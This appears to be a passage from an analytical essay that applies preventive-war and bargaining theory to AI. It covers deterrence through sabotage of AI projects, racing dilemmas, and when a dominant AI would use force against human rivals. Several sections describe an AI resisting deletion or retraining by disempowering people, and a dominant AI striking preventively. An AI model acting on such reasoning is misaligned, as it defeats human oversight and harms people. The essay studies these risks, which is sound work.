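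Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage works by disabling the project, so it can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They also think vague limits can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. They propose one fairly clear limit, on a large fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human help. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere.

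Even when sabotage fails to stop a project, it can make the project more expensive. In the example, if protecting the project raised its cost from 10 to 30, sabotage would need to work only 70% of the time to deter the project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a race would be dangerous with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

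Their reply is more convincing about why states would consider sabotage than about why sabotage would bring peace. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%. If it did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and they also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

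Mazarr proposes that both countries make their societies more resilient and promise not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that calls for an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over threats of sabotage.

Gradual change would probably help, but slow shifts can still cause war if the declining side is patient enough. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which makes them harder to destroy, but Debs and Monteiro found that peace is safest when each side can see what the other is building.

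### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But then the leader's rivals know it too, and they have reason to attack before the leader finishes.

The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. If rivals can steal the research through espionage, the United States gains little from racing, but if they can't, they may attack. Katzke and Futerman also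 warn that an AI able to defeat a superpower would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and would otherwise give a few people enormous power over their own country.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let x be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is better when

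10x > 2x + (1 − x)

which means that any x above 11% is enough. But the answer depends heavily on what a state could gain by racing alone.

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No amount is enough |

Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, so they give racing alone a low value. A leader who wanted to rule the world might value it at 12. Even a state that wants only to survive may race if it doesn't trust its rival. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, so it builds one.

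They may well be right that cautious states would prefer mutual restraint, but each would need to verify the other's restraint. They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. That seems less likely now that companies selling AI to the public also use it to speed up their own research.

### Bargaining with a rising AI

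The rising side could also be an AI with its own goals. Goldstein considers AI with roughly human-level power and gives several reasons to expect that power to grow. AI improves fairly predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. The sudden jumps worry him most, because two sides can often bargain through a gradual change.

Goldstein also argues that there is no obvious compromise over whether an AI may improve itself, because allowing even limited improvement shifts power. This seems too pessimistic. By Powell's condition, if a war would destroy 30% of what the two sides are dividing, they can still find a peaceful bargain when one side's chance of winning jumps by up to 43 percentage points. Limited improvement could therefore be a compromise like Lowfield's half-finished tower, though the two sides would have to check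 that it stayed limited. An off switch is a harder case, since a partial one would be of little use. Goldstein himself proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems.

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law puts people and AI in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. A company may legally delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower people first, which gives people another reason to shut it down.

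Threatening the AI with penalties would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. In Myerson's terms, punishment after obeying is almost as likely as punishment after disobeying. A promise not to shut it down wouldn't be credible, because people can't show that they will keep it as AI improves. Nobody could enforce a contract for peace, because whichever side broke it would leave the other unable to sue.

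One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. People might trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and ordinary courts could enforce the deal. Billions of such deals could eventually be worth more to each side than defeating the other.

Whether a dominant AI would return to force depends on how much it would lose in winning a war. Suppose it gets 6 a year from trade but could get 10 a year by seizing everything people own. If it values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's, trade is worth 120 in total and seizure is worth 200 before war losses, so it keeps trading only if it would lose more than 80 in a war. If it became strong enough to win while losing only 5, it would attack.

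Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain useful trading partners even if AI is better at everything, because an AI's time could be too valuable to spend on some tasks. This principle, known as comparative advantage, makes trading with people better than ignoring them, but not necessarily better than taking their land and power stations.

Their argument covers only moderately powerful AI. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people. Goldstein's paper also excludes such systems, comparing conflict with them to people stepping on anthills.

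### Once the AI is dominant

The preventive-war condition can be extended to that excluded case. A patient power can tolerate a rise of 25 percentage points in a rival's chance of winning if war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If a dominant AI could suppress the rival by destroying only a thousandth of it, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to bring force back.

An AI that expects to last for millions of years might also react to a rival whose power grows very slowly. Suppose the rival has no chance of winning today, but its chance rises by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, and suppressing it would destroy a thousandth of the prize. A ruler who values each year at 95% of the year before could accept a peaceful deal because the danger is so far off, but an AI that values each year at 99.99% of the year before does better to attack immediately.

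The AI would also have reason to strike on very little suspicion. Suppose it would win a war today 99.9% of the time, but a secret project could raise its rival's chance of winning to 10% next year. Under the same assumptions as in Highfield's choice about a secret tower, the AI does better by striking if it thinks such a project is more than about 1% likely.

Using force more often would not necessarily make dominance costly for the AI. If each punishment cost it a ten-thousandth as much and it punished a thousand times as often, its total enforcement costs would still fall by 90%. Its targets would bear most of the harm.

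A rival that can see all this may decide not to rise, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, and then the AI doesn't have to strike. But not building a tower is a fairly small sacrifice. If the AI reacted to a change of a tenth of a point, people might have to give up new universities, chip factories or even population growth. They would also need to know which kinds of growth were safe.

The AI could make refraining easier by forbidding only a few things, such as training powerful new AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, so violations would be hard to hide. But they expect that AI development may eventually need less computing power and fewer central facilities. The AI would then have to watch far more places or act on weaker evidence.

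### What might hold a dominant AI back

Shared gains would make force less attractive. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. If a country with a decisive advantage attacked, it might still lose trade or divert resources from its own growth, and some of its cities might be at risk if the enemy's nuclear weapons survived. If a war would end trade worth 5% of the prize, the AI could tolerate a rise of about 5 points instead of a tenth of a point.

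But trade protects people better from elimination than from smaller uses of force. An AI that could disable one laboratory overnight might keep trading with everyone else.

The two sides could also agree on limits before the AI became dominant. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules forbidding its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and requiring it to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly, and thinks most other promises would stop binding the winner once nobody could pressure it. A limit on growth might partly enforce itself. People would stay below it because the AI would otherwise strike, and the AI would leave them alone because striking would be worse for it than living with the remaining danger. If the AI could strike with almost no loss to itself, though, the limit would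 have to be extremely strict.

A lead that widened on its own would remove the AI's motive for preventive war, because its rivals would be growing weaker anyway. Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration is probably due to AI.

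Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this makes a self-reinforcing acceleration more likely but far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power could slow progress later. Rivals might also speed up just as much, or steal the leader's models.

Even if the lead did widen, the weaker side would be the one losing power. A rival whose chance of winning was about to fall from 5% to 1% would have a reason to attack now if fighting destroyed less than about 4% of the prize. This motive disappears only when the rival has almost nothing left to lose. If fighting would destroy 0.1% of the prize, one side or the other would have a reason for preventive war until the rival's chance of winning was below about 0.1% and not rising.
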